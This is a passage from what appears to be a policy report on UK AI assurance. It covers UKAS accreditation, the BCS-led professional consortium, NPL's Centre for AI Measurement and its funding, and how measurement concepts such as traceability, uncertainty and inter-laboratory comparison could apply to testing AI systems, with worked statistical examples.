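UKAS welcomed the roadmap and said its pilot was in line with it. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, called the pilot a way of "laying the foundations for trust in AI". UKAS did not respond to DSIT's claim that the market was too immature, and it continued its accreditation work.

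UKAS has since begun to support the professional route too. DSIT had complained that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. In August 2026 PECB, which certifies individuals, announced that UKAS had extended its accreditation to cover the certification of people who implement or audit AI management systems. This partly answers the complaint, though auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 is only one kind of AI assurance.

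In June 2026 the government launched the BCS-led consortium promised in its roadmap, which UKAS, BSI and NPL helped to found. Industry contributes through an advisory group led by the technology trade association techUK. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes BCS as the chair, whereas BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* calls its chief executive, Sharron Gunn, vice chair. Gunn wants members of the profession eventually to hold registrations and certifications.

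The consortium's planned skills framework will overlap with the auditor requirements in ISO/IEC 42006. If the two differ, an auditor could qualify for the professional register but not for work on accredited audits, or the reverse. UKAS and BSI know the existing requirements well and could prevent this.

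## Measurement: what NPL adds and what AI testing still lacks

Professional registers and certificates of good management don't measure how well an AI system works. NPL and UKAS together already support performance measurements for physical products, and their arrangement shows what AI testing would need.

### How laboratories check a physical measurement

Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps vaccines that must stay between 2°C and 8°C. A calibration laboratory compares the pharmacy's thermometer with a more accurate one, which another laboratory has compared with a more accurate one still, and so on up to the national standard. A measurement result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons like this links it to a reference. NPL links its national standards to the International System of Units (SI).

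Every comparison adds some uncertainty, which is usually stated as a range likely to contain the true value. If the laboratory's own thermometer is uncertain by 0.03°C and the comparison adds 0.04°C, the total is 0.05°C, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A reading of 7.9°C is then enough to show that the fridge is cold enough, but it would not be if the uncertainty were 0.5°C.

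Laboratories also check repeatability, which is how closely results agree when the same person measures the same thing again with the same equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results from different laboratories agree.

UKAS assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. A laboratory must use suitable methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, trace them to a reference and, where possible, compare them with those of other laboratories. UKAS (2022) counted more than 1,500 accredited laboratories in the UK, in fields from forensics to toys.

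UKAS also accredits organisations that run the comparisons. In May 2026, for example, it accredited the company LGC to provide proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and the provider compares their results (UKAS, 2026).

### What these ideas could mean for AI

There is no SI unit for how well software ranks job applicants. If a laboratory cannot trace a result to the SI, ISO/IEC 17025 allows it to use another reference, such as a clearly described method that users accept. Laboratories measure the hardness of steel this way. A machine presses a point into the metal, and laboratories agree on the point's shape and the force applied because the result depends on both.

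Testers could likewise agree on a set of questions, the wording of the prompts, the marking rules and the version of the AI system. A score would then be traceable to that method, but somebody would have to establish separately whether it predicts how the system performs in practice.

Repeatability is fairly easy to measure. Many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently when asked again, but a laboratory can run the test repeatedly and report the spread of scores. Reproducibility is harder because a small change in the prompt can alter the score, and a developer may update a model without telling the people testing it. Two laboratories could then report different scores for what they believe is the same system.

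### A worked example

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI systems that answer customers' questions. Each system answers its own random set of 200 questions. System A gets 180 right, or 90%, and System B gets 186 right, or 93%.

For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For System A this gives 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. If the bank asked every question in the pool from which it drew the 200, System A would probably score between 86% and 94%.

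The margin of error is larger for the gap between the systems because both scores are uncertain: 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.93 × 0.07/200) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −2.5 to +8.5 points. This includes zero, so the bank cannot tell which system is better. With the same scores, it would need about 670 questions per system for the gap to exceed the margin.

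Giving both systems the same 200 questions would often take less effort. If System B answered correctly everything that System A did and six more, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If System B instead got 16 questions right that System A missed, but missed 10 that System A got right, it would still score six higher, but the evidence that it was better would be weak.

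All these margins cover only the chance involved in which questions were picked for the test. Suppose the bank tested routine questions, but a quarter of its real customers ask about fraud, where System A is right only 60% of the time. Its accuracy in use would be 82.5%, below the range of 86% to 94%. A test with 20,000 routine questions would shrink the margin to 0.4 points but still overstate the system's accuracy for this bank.

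Marking can also distort the score. If the marker misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a system that answers 90% of questions correctly will score about 86%. The score may be too high if the developer trained the system on the test questions.

A buyer therefore needs more than a score and a margin. Crick (2026) writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user must also understand the test conditions and how far the results apply in the user's own setting. NPL takes a similar view. *Getting the Measure of AI*, by Stacie Hoffmann, who heads NPL's data science and AI department, includes a principle that AI assurance should measure real-world outcomes and not just the model.

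### NPL's research on AI

NPL was studying these problems before the government gave it a centre for them. In the NPL report *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argued that testers should examine an AI system's trustworthiness as well as its accuracy and performance, and described the basic phases of such a test.

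Much of NPL's applied work concerns AI that interprets physical measurements. In QUMPHY, a European project, it is studying how to quantify the uncertainty of machine learning that assesses heart health using data from light sensors in wearable devices. NPL has also applied its methods to wearables that doctors can use to screen patients for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

Uncertainty matters here because a doctor has to decide which patients to examine further. Suppose the software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having atrial fibrillation. If about 80 of them have it, the doctor can rely on the software's percentages. If only 50 do, the percentages are too high, and the doctor would be wrong to rely on them even if the software usually ranked patients in the right order.

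NPL is also helping to write guidance for a new standard on automatic pollen monitoring and is taking part in a project to validate AI that detects disease in medical images. Another NPL scientist, James Adams, works on tests of police facial recognition, including how its performance varies between demographic groups.

In all these fields, testers can find out the right answer independently. An electrocardiogram can confirm atrial fibrillation, a person with a microscope can identify pollen, and the organisers of a facial recognition test can check who is in each photograph. Nobody has an equally good way to find out which of 200 job applicants an employer should have shortlisted. NPL's experience will therefore help most where AI does a job that resembles measurement. For recruitment software, people must first agree on what a good result is.

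### The Centre for AI Measurement

The government's main investment in this work is NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice of 7 January, put the contract's value at £10.5 million, or £12.6 million with VAT. DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, for an estimated four years from April 2026. NPL announced the centre on 29 January, and Hoffmann was its head by the time it launched.

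According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will develop the science behind AI testing, help companies develop and try out new assurance methods, and improve coordination among people working on assurance. The science includes defining what a test measures and quantifying the uncertainty of the result, the two main difficulties in the bank's example.

In September 2026 NPL opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems the centre should address first. It asked developers, assurance firms, buyers, regulators and others what they could not yet test, why, and where public support would help. The deadline was 9 October, so the centre was still choosing its priorities six months after the contract was due to begin.

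NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November at its site in Teddington. The programme included a government keynote by an official from BIST and two talks by NPL scientists about "AI measurement protocols", one of them on protocols "in action", so NPL had probably drafted some methods by then. But neither its launch page nor its AI research overview presents a finished protocol or a test result from the centre. For now, the centre offers buyers little to help them compare products.

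The speakers came from NPL, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and several companies and research bodies, but none was listed as representing UKAS or BSI. The closest link was Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and sits on BSI's AI committee. UKAS and BSI staff may have attended. Both bodies will need to take part if the centre's protocols are to become standards or the basis for accreditation.

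### How the centre relates to the £11 million fund

In its September 2025 assurance roadmap, DSIT also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways of finding and addressing the risks of highly capable AI. Applications for the first round were to open in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the centre's £10.5 million comes from this fund.

NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver on the fund's objectives. The trade publication ITPro, in *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, reported that creating the centre "forms part of" the fund. However, the government listed the two separately in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published the same month as the contract, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in March. The progress report also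 repeated that the fund would open for applications in the spring.

If the centre's money comes from the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else, and the contract including VAT costs more than the whole fund. If the money is separate, the government has committed £21.5 million in total. The similar amounts and NPL's description make an overlap more likely, but DSIT did not mention the fund in the contract notice and no official statement confirms or rules out an overlap, so it would be unsafe to add the two figures together.

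There is also no public sign that the spring round opened. In July, the OECD's database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the £11 million as money the fund "will issue". NPL planned to use the November launch to explain "future funding and support opportunities", so it may be distributing some of the money itself, and an assurance start-up looking for a grant could ask it.

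### The centre and the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute also measures AI, but it has a narrower purpose and far more money. It studies the security risks of the most advanced models, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. DSIT wanted the fund to support assurance across the wider AI supply chain, including companies that build products on those models and organisations that use them. The recruitment software firm would have more reason to approach NPL's centre than the institute.

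The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, more than twenty times the value of the centre's contract. By January 2026 the institute had over 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. But as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out, it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models before release, so it relies on their goodwill. A laboratory can test a product already on sale without early access, although it may still need the vendor's help to see the data or the model inside.

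The two remits overlap. Under its contract with DSIT, NPL is to research performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", which the institute also studies. The institute also works on general questions of measurement. It represents the UK in an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the United States, Japan and the EU. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

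This overlap could be useful, since a sound way to estimate uncertainty works for tests of a chatbot's legal advice as well as tests of its hacking skills. Both bodies also have plenty of work to do. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) described an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. But if the institute and the centre recommended different methods for the same test, laboratories would have to choose between them.

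### What it would take to accredit AI testing

UKAS does not appear to have accredited any laboratory to test AI systems. The AI accreditation programme it has publicised concerns the certification of management systems. However, one of its many accredited laboratories could still have added an AI test to its schedule without much publicity.

Before accrediting such a laboratory, UKAS would need a sound method to assess it against. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory develop its own method if it shows that the method works, so UKAS would not have to wait for a published standard. But without a shared method, two competent laboratories could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and the software shortlists exactly those 90 people. A laboratory that compares overall shortlisting rates will report a 10-point gap between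 men and women, while one that compares only qualified applicants will report no gap.

Both laboratories have calculated correctly, so better statistics cannot settle the disagreement. Employers, regulators and applicants' representatives would have to decide which measure suits the purpose, and a standards committee is a reasonable place to do it. A careless choice can do harm. DSIT cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

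Laboratories would then have to compare their results. Suppose two of them test the same system by the same method, and one reports 88% and the other 94%, each with an uncertainty of 2 points. Metrologists divide the difference by the combined uncertainty, which is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The ratio here is about 2.1, and a ratio above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory has made a mistake or understated its uncertainty.

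This is easier for AI than for physical products in one respect, because every laboratory can receive an identical copy of a model, whereas a water sample can change in the post. But the developer has to agree, and many would refuse to send their most valuable software to a dozen laboratories. A secure computing environment might help, because outsiders could test the model there without taking a copy. DSIT noted that the AI Security Institute had piloted one with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

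UKAS would also need assessors who understand AI tests. The people it recruited for its ISO/IEC 42001 programme know how to assess auditors of management systems, but an assessor of a testing laboratory would have to notice, for example, that the test questions had leaked into a model's training data, or that the laboratory had tried ten prompts and reported only the best score. NPL's scientists have some of the right expertise, but if NPL also sold AI tests, UKAS would have to exclude them from decisions about NPL's competitors.

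Assessors would probably also have to judge the laboratory's own use of AI, since testers often use one language model to mark the answers of another. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, give guidance to accredited bodies that use AI in their work. A laboratory must tell its accreditation body when it introduces AI into its assessments and how much it relies on the AI. If the AI helps with an evaluation, the laboratory must validate it and train staff not to trust it too readily. The laboratory must not let AI make the final decision on whether a product meets the requirements.
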